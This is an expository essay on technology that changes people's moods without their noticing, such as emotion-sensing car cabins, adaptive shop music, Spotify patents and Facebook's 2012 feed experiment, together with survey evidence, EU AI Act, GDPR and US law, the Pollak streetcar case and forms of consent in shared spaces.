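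Advertising can also make a car sound more perceptive than it is. In a factsheet for its VLE van, Mercedes-Benz (2026) describes the voice assistant as "empathetic like a friend". The factsheet lists functions such as answering questions, remembering the conversation and animating a star on the screen, but not detecting how the driver feels. Buyers could wrongly believe that the car monitors their emotions, which would make it harder for them to know what they are agreeing to.

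Xiao Meng, a Baidu executive, describes a driver stuck in rush-hour traffic who frowns, slaps the steering wheel, complains faster and louder and keeps braking hard. The system, Dora, classifies him as irritated. It switches to a gentler voice, lowers the temperature slightly, suggests a soothing song and asks whether he wants to take a quieter road. The driver can refuse the song and the new route. He would probably not notice that the voice and temperature had changed because of his mood, so he could hardly object. The same system can therefore ask permission for obvious changes while making less noticeable ones without asking.

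*未来的AI座舱能治“路怒”？* (青蜂侠Bee, 2026) describes a similar cabin that researchers at Tsinghua University are working on and that is not yet in wide use on roads. The cabin offers music or films when the driver is relaxed, and uses its voice and coloured light to soothe them when traffic has upset them. If the driver is close to road rage, it speaks less often to avoid making things worse.

A demonstration is weak evidence of what will reach customers. Kia showed prototypes of an emotion-responsive cabin called R.E.A.D. in 2019, and Verdict reported that their seats vibrated in response to music. The light described in Kia's current manual can follow the mood of a song, but not the driver's mood. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026) begins with another trade-show vision, in which a car recognises a girl on her birthday and plays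 her favourite song before anyone speaks. This would require information about her identity and the date, but not about her mood.

### Music in shops and on phones

Music software for shops relies mainly on the time of day, the noise level and sales data. Soundtrack Your Brand lets businesses schedule different playlists for different hours. Qsic has offered software that measures a shop's noise with microphones and adjusts the volume to match. These companies, like Storemoods, explain their aims to retailers, but shoppers usually learn nothing about how the software chose the music.

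Some companies want to go further. McStay's *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* describes keen interest in using emotion-sensing to "regulate and optimize" how people feel in shops, restaurants and other places. Developers often say their systems do not identify anyone. Anonymity may protect shoppers' privacy, but it does little to limit influence. A shop could slow its music whenever people in the queue looked tense on average, without identifying any of them.

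A Canadian case shows how little visitors may learn about such sensing. In 2018 the property company Cadillac Fairview had cameras inside the digital directories at 12 of its shopping centres, with software that estimated visitors' age and gender. Canada's privacy commissioners found in 2020 that the system had captured about five million images. The company said stickers at the entrances had informed visitors, but the commissioners found this notice inadequate. The system did not estimate moods or change the music, but one that did both could use the same equipment.

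Listening apps disclose more to people, partly because users have to open them. Endel's app generates soundscapes for purposes such as focus and sleep, and can base them on the time, the weather, and the listener's movement and heart rate. The listener picks the purpose and gives the phone permission to share the data. From 2015 to 2018, Spotify's app had a similar feature for runners, which measured their steps per minute and played songs at that tempo.

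Most of Spotify's personalisation needs no sensors. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that its recommender uses people's past listening, data about similar users, analysis of the audio and the language people use about songs. Since 2023 Spotify has also offered "daylist", a playlist that changes several times a day to match what someone usually plays at that hour. Its titles often name a mood, so listeners can see what Spotify has guessed. In 2016 the advertising group WPP announced a partnership with Spotify that would give WPP insights into how users' music related to their moods and activities. Someone who puts on a sad playlist may expect the app to suggest more sad songs but not realise that the choice also interests advertisers.

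Patents go well beyond these products. *Human-First, Please* (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2023) examines patents from Amazon and Spotify for profiling people's emotions from biometric signals and offering them tailored services and adverts. One that Amazon obtained in 2018 includes a voice assistant that detects a user coughing, suggests a recipe for chicken soup and offers to order cough drops.

Spotify obtained a patent in January 2021 for choosing music based on a user's speech and background noise. The system could infer emotional state, gender, age or accent from the speech, and whether the user was alone from the noise. When the campaign group Access Now objected, Spotify replied that it had never used the technology in its products and had no plans to. More than 180 musicians and organisations then asked it to promise never to use, license or sell the invention. A company can hold a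 patent for years without building the invention, so a patent is better evidence that engineers have considered an idea than that customers will encounter it.

### Facebook's experiment on emotional posts

Platforms seldom publish experiments on their users' moods. The one large exception is a 2014 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered content rather than surroundings by changing which friends' posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people.

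Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook left out a share of the positive posts from some people's feeds and a share of the negative posts from others'. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

People who saw fewer positive posts used a share of positive words that was 0.1 percentage points lower, and they used slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the control group would have used a higher share of positive words than someone who saw fewer positive posts about 50.6 times in 100. The researchers could detect such a small difference only because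 they had so many participants. They argued that it still mattered, because on a platform of Facebook's size even a smaller effect would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

The study may not have changed anyone's mood. People may have just matched their friends' tone, and software that counts words treats "not happy" as positive. The study is weak evidence of how strong any effect of ambient systems would be, because reading a friend's bad news is very different from hearing a slower song. It is more useful for showing how people react when they find out.

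Many people were angry, mainly about consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. *Forbes* then reported that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal published an expression of concern, noting that participants may not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the study had caused.

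Facebook's defenders, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, pointed out that the company was already selecting the posts in every feed, and that without experiments nobody would know how this affected people. Meyer and co-workers later tested whether people object to experiments themselves. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, published in 2019, they described two policies to participants, such as two ways of reminding doctors about safety precautions. Participants often found it acceptable to impose either policy on everybody, but less acceptable to randomly assign people to one or the other and compare the results.

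The clothes shop's software runs such an experiment every day. Its customers might accept either slow or fast music and still dislike the idea of a computer testing both on them. If so, a survey about background music alone will overestimate how many people accept software that learns from their reactions.

Neither side of the dispute shows that accepting a data policy was enough. Facebook's users had agreed to broad terms on the use of their data, but this was not standing consent. They did not know about the experiment, and the only way to opt out of it was to stop using the site.

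### What surveys find

Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024), in *On manipulation by emotional AI*, asked 2,068 UK adults in summer 2022 about ten uses of technology that tries to measure emotions. For most of the ten, a majority were uncomfortable. The paper concentrates on two of the uses, fake media and toys. The toy is closer to an ambient system, because it would listen to a child's tone of voice and try to cheer the child up if they sounded sad.

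In the survey, 38% thought the toy sounded like fun and were comfortable with it, 34% were not comfortable, and 28% did not know. But 68% had concerns about where the data would go, for example to advertisers who wanted to sell the child more toys, and 63% had concerns about what the toy might tell the child or advise the child to do. These two figures are too close to show that people worry much more about data than about influence. The wording may also have raised both figures, since each statement began with "I would have concerns" and people tend to agree with statements put to them.

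Before the survey, Bakir and colleagues held ten online focus groups with 46 people. A moderator took them through a story that included a music service, a home assistant, a hire car, an emotion-sensing toy and a social media feed. Participants raised manipulation mainly when discussing the feed and the toy. One man, objecting to AI that exploits feelings, said, "It's a human emotion. We own it." People may find a music service less threatening, or it may not have occurred to them that music could be used to manipulate them. The moderators did not ask specifically about manipulation, so either explanation is possible.

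Whether people say they accept a technology depends strongly on what it is used for. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, surveyed 4,109 people about facial recognition, which identifies people but does not estimate their moods. About 70% thought the police should be allowed to use it in criminal investigations, but only 7% approved of supermarkets using it to track shoppers. The two uses also differ in who benefits, so the figures cannot separate dislike of tracking for sales from a general distrust of companies.

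Acceptance also depends on whether the data can identify people. In a 2015 survey of about 2,000 British adults, McStay found that roughly half rejected emotion detection in any form. About three in ten accepted it if the data could not identify them, and only about 8% accepted it if the data could. The developers who promise anonymity are therefore responding to a real concern, but their promise would not satisfy the half who reject emotion detection altogether.

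Studies of nudges help to separate objections to a measure's purpose from objections to its secrecy. In a survey of 563 Americans, Sunstein found that 74% supported graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, but only about four in ten supported showing cinema audiences messages against smoking and overeating that flashed by too quickly to notice. Both measures promote health, so the secrecy probably explains much of the difference. Even so, a striking number of people accepted subliminal messages in a good cause. A shop using them to sell more coats could expect less sympathy, because it has a commercial motive that a government health campaign lacks.

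Gidon Felsen and co-workers compared the two kinds of method more directly in 2013. They asked people to choose between options such as two jobs, one of which came with a programme to help them make better decisions. Some read about a programme that worked through conscious thought, others about one that worked unconsciously. People generally preferred the conscious kind, but how strongly depended on the situation.

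People also judge a method by what it has been used for. In experiments published in 2017, David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers found that Americans thought better of nudges in general after reading about one that served a policy they supported, and worse after reading about one that served a policy they opposed. So a survey about "music that adapts to your mood" would probably get different answers if its example were a car that calms drivers rather than a shop that sells more coats. To find out what people think of the method itself, researchers would have to describe the same adjustment each time and vary only its aim.

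Some evidence suggests that control separately affects whether people accept a system. Berkeley Dietvorst and co-workers reported in 2018 that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect forecasting program if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the people who tried El Ali's vibrating and warming news videos thought the stimulation could help if they controlled it. A volume knob or an "off" button might therefore make people more willing to accept a system without giving them much more say over its aims. These studies suggest that people care about purpose, secrecy, control and data, but none measured all four in the same system, so the results can't be used to rank them.

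### What people say and what they do

Many people behave as if they care less about privacy than they say they do. In a 2014 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students for their friends' email addresses. Students offered a free pizza were much more likely to give real ones, whatever they had said about privacy. A discount might likewise persuade drivers who dislike emotion-sensing to switch it on.

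When Joseph Turow and colleagues surveyed 1,506 Americans in 2015, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. People like this may click "agree" because they see no point in refusing, so clicking it would not prove that they had stopped minding.

They may also misjudge what they are agreeing to. General Motors sold information about its customers' driving, including hard braking and speeding, to data brokers that supplied insurers. Some drivers whose premiums rose had not realised they were enrolled in the scheme. The company stopped in March 2024 after *The New York Times* reported on it. A driver who accepts a calming feature today cannot know whether the maker will later sell her pulse data.

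People also reject features they would probably endorse in a survey. In a study published in 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, checked 983 cars brought to dealers for service. Forward-collision warning was on in 93% of the cars that had it. Systems that warn drivers or correct them when they drift out of their lane were on in only 51%. Drivers tend to find lane warnings annoying, which at least reminds them that they can switch the warnings off. Drivers who leave a calming feature on may never have noticed it.

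## What the law says about unnoticed influence on mood

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of unnoticed influence, and other European and American laws deal with bodily data, unfair selling and hidden advertising. Lawmakers rarely had background music in mind when they wrote these laws, so a company's duties depend less on how much its system changes people's moods than on what the system measures and how much harm it could do.

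### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
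4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition with examples. Courts do not have to follow them, but national authorities probably will. Those authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts causation as a fifth condition, because an authority also needs a plausible link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

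The clothes shop whose software adjusts the music's tempo according to the takings could first argue that the software is not AI. The Commission's separate guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude very simple predictors, such as software that forecasts from past averages. A program that keeps average takings for each tempo is not much more complicated, although it also uses those averages to set the tempo and keeps learning. A commercial product that pools data from many shops would probably count as AI.

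The shop's technique may well meet the first condition. The European Commission's examples of purposefully manipulative techniques include using background audio or images to alter people's moods, for instance by making them more anxious, and so influencing their behaviour to the point of significant harm. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

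The music might also be subliminal in the Act's sense. The European Commission first describes subliminal techniques broadly, as ones where people are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Much ordinary shop music fits this description. But most of the Commission's examples involve things people do not consciously perceive, such as sounds masked by other sounds, and customers can hear the shop's music. The calming car fits the examples better, because it slows the song too little for the driver to hear the change.

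The second and third conditions are harder to meet. The European Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, though an authority only has to show that such an effect is likely. The Commission also thinks that people need some knowledge of how the AI system may affect their behaviour to make an informed decision. Few customers know how tempo affects them, but their ignorance is not enough, because the music must also appreciably impair their ability to decide. The shop could cite the Dutch beauty shops, where tempo had no clear effect on total sales. An authority could answer with the shop's own data, because software that compares takings at different tempos records how well it works. A company that has advertised a 10% rise in sales would also struggle to argue that the music has no effect.

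The shop almost certainly avoids the prohibition because it does not meet the fourth condition, significant harm. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the European Commission would consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. However, the effect on individuals must always be significant. Suppose a chain's music leads ten million customers to spend €1 more each. The total is €10 million, but each customer has spent only €1 more and received something in return.

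The shop can also rely on Recital 29, an introductory passage of the Act, under which common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Playing music to customers is a very common commercial practice. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

A casino that used the same software to keep people gambling would face more legal risk, since its customers can lose their savings. The calming car could also cause serious harm, even though its maker has better motives. Li and colleagues found that slow music can tire drivers on a long trip, and a drowsy driver can kill someone. The Act counts harm to other people as well as to the driver. An authority would still have to show that the music impaired a decision, such as whether to stop for a rest. A maker that limited how long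 the calming music could play would have a good defence.

The European Commission discusses a music platform that infers its users' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission thinks this is unlikely to cause significant harm, because people are just listening to music. The same reasoning would permit most playlists, but the example does not settle the case of the calming car, because the platform follows people's moods and does not try to change them.

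The European Commission does not consider it manipulative for a system to use subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language, if the system operates transparently and people freely choose to use it. People can therefore agree in advance to an influence they will not notice when it happens. A driver who switches on a calming feature after reading a clear explanation is in much the same position.

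A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Tiredness is not a listed vulnerability, so a supermarket that plays music to tired weekday shoppers would not fall under this ban. The European Commission does not count even loneliness as a vulnerability covered by the ban.

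The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, published on EUR-Lex, leaves Article 5(1)(a) unchanged. It adds bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the older bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the new ones since 2 December 2026.

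### Systems that recognise emotions, and systems that need not

The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission interprets "biometric data" broadly to include heartbeats, voices, facial expressions and typing patterns. The definition excludes AI systems that infer emotions from the wording of a text.

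The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a smartwatch that uses heart rate to monitor its wearer's mood as an emotion recognition system, even if nobody else sees the results. They do not classify a camera that detects a drowsy driver as one, because physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions.

The calming car lies between these examples. If its software labels a fast pulse "stressed" or "angry", it probably recognises emotions. If it only tries to lower the pulse to 72 beats a minute, the maker could argue that it measures a physical state. But promising to detect stress would undermine this argument, because a system's legal purpose depends partly on how its maker advertises it.

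A similar distinction applies to a shop that responds to its customers' average mood. The European Commission does not count systems as emotion recognition if they analyse the general noise and mood in a place without inferring any individual's emotions. But the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* do count cameras that screen individual faces, voices and movements at a concert, even though the organisers only want to know where the crowd is turning aggressive. The rules therefore do not cover software that turns down the music when a microphone picks up less noise, but they probably do cover software that averages the expressions of everyone in the queue, even if it identifies nobody.

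The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission applies this to shops and cars where people work. A supermarket may not use cameras to track its employees' emotions. This ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' emotions, but it would have to keep its staff out of the analysis.

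The safety exception is narrow. The European Commission rejects general monitoring of employees' stress but accepts measuring stress where it poses a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. A haulage company might be able to justify a system that detects when a lorry driver is furious, but it could not use the readings to assess the driver's performance. The ban also protects the shop assistant who hears the playlist all day from software that reads her mood, but it does not cover software that changes her mood without reading it.

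Since 2 August 2026, companies and public bodies that legally use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they can do this with a sign at the entrance, an icon or a pop-up message, no later than when the exposure begins. The Act does not require them to say why they use the system, so a shop could comply with a sign that mentions emotion recognition but not the music. The duty does not apply to private use, so a driver need not tell her passengers, but a taxi company would have to.

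Stricter duties, such as managing risks and documenting how the system works, were due to start on the same day. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. A maker that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Carmakers that want to avoid the requirements therefore have a reason to launch early.

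None of these rules on emotion recognition applies to the clothes shop. Suppose a rival across the street uses cameras to slow its music whenever customers look tense. The rival has to put up a notice and, from late 2027, use a system that meets the stricter requirements. The clothes shop's software uses only sales data from the tills, but it may learn that slow music sells more at half past five, when people arrive tense from work. Both shops would then relax the same customers, but only the rival would have to tell them. To close this gap, lawmakers would have to regulate what software adjusts and what it is set to maximise, as well as what it senses.

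### European rules on data and selling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company processes information, such as a driver's pulse, about an identifiable person. The company must tell the driver what it will use the information for, which is more than the sign the AI Act requires. It also needs a legal basis, such as consent, which must be free, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. If the pulse reveals something about the driver's health, the company will usually need her explicit consent.

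This is the closest European law comes to requiring standing consent for the calming car. The driver agrees to her data being used for a stated purpose, and the company cannot simply start using her pulse to time adverts. But she consents to the processing of her data, and the law covers the influence only because it is the purpose of that processing. The GDPR does not apply to a system that can influence people without personal data, such as one that uses only a shop's total takings for an hour, which are not information about any identifiable customer.

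EU vehicle safety rules set further limits on the cameras required in new cars. Drowsiness and distraction systems may keep only the data they need, must delete it immediately after processing and may not share it with anyone else. A carmaker that wanted to use the same camera to estimate moods would have to justify that use separately, and would probably need the driver's consent.

Consumer law comes closer to regulating influence itself. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or is likely to. The European Commission notes that this law has no threshold of significant harm. A practice that leads ten million customers to spend an extra €1 each could therefore count as a material distortion.

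In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer, though reasonably observant, can have cognitive biases. Someone swayed by a song may therefore still count as an average consumer. The shop has a better defence in arguing that its music meets the standard of professional diligence, since honest shopkeepers have played music for decades. The artificial bread smell in Barnhill's supermarket would be easier to challenge, because it can mislead customers about what is on sale.

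Bans on subliminal advertising do not cover sound from a shop's loudspeakers or a scent released inside a car. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, but it covers only television and online video. British broadcasting law is worded more broadly. It covers techniques that influence people's minds without their being "aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred", which describes a good deal of background music, but it applies only to television and radio.

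The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative interface design, addictive features and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some years. A law about digital services might cover an audio app that keeps sad users listening, but it would need careful drafting to cover a physical shop whose software never deals with customers directly.

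### American law and UNESCO's recommendation

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal consumer law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

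This test is stricter for the shop than the AI Act's in how it treats small harms. The FTC wrote in a 1980 policy statement that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so small harms to the ten million customers could together count as substantial. Customers also cannot reasonably avoid an influence they do not know about. But the FTC would have to show that buying more injured them, when they received goods they had chosen and may have enjoyed the music. The policy statement also largely excludes emotional harm, so an altered mood would rarely be enough.

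The FTC has had more success with data. In January 2025 it announced a settlement with General Motors over selling data about its customers' driving. The company may not give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and it generally needs customers' express consent to collect data from their cars. If a carmaker sold drivers' pulse readings without telling them, the FTC could bring a similar case.

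State laws on manipulative AI address more serious dangers than a playlist that changes someone's mood. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or deploying AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. New York requires companies that offer AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. A car designed to calm the people in it could give similar reminders.

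Several states protect neural data, but their definitions differ:

- **California** covers data from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, unless a company infers it from non-neural information. Skin conductance might qualify, because nerves control sweating, but a company could argue that it measures sweat and only infers what the nerves are doing.
- **Colorado** covers bodily data more widely, including physiological measurements, but only if a company uses or intends to use them for identification. A car that reads a driver's pulse to choose a song may not need to identify her from it.
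- **Connecticut** covers measurements of the central nervous system. A headband that records brain signals would fall under this, while a pulse sensor would not.

UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers brain data and other bodily data that let software infer mental states. UNESCO wants governments to regulate products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, and to ensure that consumers get clear information about them. The recommendation also addresses the possibility of marketing to people while they sleep. Because it concerns technology that measures or affects the nervous system, it applies at most marginally to a playlist that learns from till data.

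### Radio in the streetcars

American judges considered captive listeners long before anyone could adapt music to them. In the late 1940s the Capital Transit Company, which ran streetcars and buses in Washington, D.C., began fitting them with loudspeakers that played a local radio station. About 90% of the programming was music, and the rest was half announcements and half advertising. The company earned money from the broadcasts.

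Some passengers complained, and the city's Public Utilities Commission held hearings. In a survey, 76.3% of passengers favoured the broadcasts, 13.9% did not care and 3.2% did not know. Another 6.6% were against, but more than half said they would not oppose the will of the majority, which left 3% firmly opposed. The commission allowed the broadcasts, reasoning that they did not harm passengers' comfort or safety.

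Two passengers, Franklin Pollak and Guy Martin, took the matter to court. They won on appeal over the announcements and adverts, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to one in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak*. Justice Harold Burton wrote that people on public transport do not have the same right to privacy as they have at home, because other passengers have interests too. He also noted that the broadcasts did not substantially interfere with conversation and that nobody claimed they contained propaganda. Justice Felix Frankfurter took no part in the case because, he explained, he was a victim of the practice and felt too strongly about it.

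Justice William O. Douglas dissented. He argued that people can switch off a radio at home or walk out of a restaurant, but many streetcar passengers have no other way to get to work. They can only sit and listen, or "try not to listen". Nobody had ordered them to hear the programmes, but he thought circumstances could compel people just as effectively. He also feared what a government could do with such an audience if it chose the programmes.

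The ruling does not apply directly to a private shop, because the US Constitution restrains governments. The justices assumed that the city's regulation of the streetcars involved the government enough for the Constitution to apply. The reasoning in the case is still useful. Customers in a clothes shop can leave, like Douglas's restaurant guests, but shop assistants are more like his passengers because they have to stay.

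Unnoticed influence strengthens his objection in one way, because a passenger who tries not to listen may still respond to the tempo. People also would not have objected at the hearings to an effect they had not noticed. The 76.3% in favour approved of music on the way to work. If the company had used it to make them more receptive to the adverts, the survey would not have shown whether they accepted that.

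### Consent in shared spaces

The streetcar dispute was partly about who may give permission when everyone hears the same music. There are at least four possibilities.

| Form of consent | How it works | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opt-in | Each person agrees before the system acts on them | Headphones; a car with one occupant | One person can block it for everybody |
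| Standing consent | A person agrees once to a stated influence and purpose, and can withdraw | A driver's own car | People forget they agreed, and it does not cover passengers |
| Notice with an off switch | The system runs until someone switches it off | Hotel rooms; individual desks | In a shop, usually nobody but the staff can reach the switch |
| Collective decision | A group or its representatives decide | Employees; regular passengers | The majority can overrule those who suffer most |

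Individual opt-in respects each person's wishes but soon becomes impossible in a group. Suppose a streetcar carries 50 passengers and each has a 3% chance of being firmly opposed to the music, as in the Washington survey. If their opinions are independent, the chance that nobody on board is firmly opposed is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

Music could then play on about one trip in five. If all of the 6.6% who opposed it could refuse, it could play on only about one trip in 30. In practice, a rule requiring everyone's agreement would mean silence, even if most passengers enjoyed the music.

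Standing consent suits the calming car because the driver sets the target, feels the effect and can withdraw consent. Her permission should name the aim ("keep me calm in traffic"), what the car may adjust and which data it may use. A log of the car's actions would let her check whether they stayed within these terms. She cannot consent for a passenger, but the car could ask him, or switch the feature off when it detects a second person. Standing consent is much less useful in the shop because, even if one customer agreed through a loyalty app, everyone beside her would still hear the music.

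A notice works only if people can act on it. A hotel guest who reads that the lighting adapts to her can turn it off, but if a notice says that a shop's music adapts to sales, customers who object can only leave. Shared spaces can offer a choice without requiring everyone to agree by setting aside quiet areas or times. Trains have quiet carriages, and some British supermarkets have quiet hours without music, introduced mainly for autistic customers. Experiments on nudges suggest that a notice alone often leaves an influence about as strong as before, so offering an alternative protects people more.

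The case for a collective decision is clearest for employees, who spend whole days in the same place, can elect representatives and may be afraid to refuse individually. For that last reason, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers that employees can rarely consent freely when their employer asks. The European Commission notes that employers must consult workers or their representatives when they introduce emotion recognition for permitted medical or safety purposes. A shop could also consult its staff about a tempo controller, although the AI Act does not require it. Owners may resist, because sales fell in the Stockholm fashion shops that gave employees a say.

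Customers are harder to consult because they change every hour. A shop could survey them, as the streetcar company's supporters did, but it would have to describe the music's purpose as well as the music. A majority has a stronger claim to decide about a mild annoyance than about something that gives a few people migraines or panic attacks. The Washington company could have played music for the majority and kept one in every few cars silent for the 3%.
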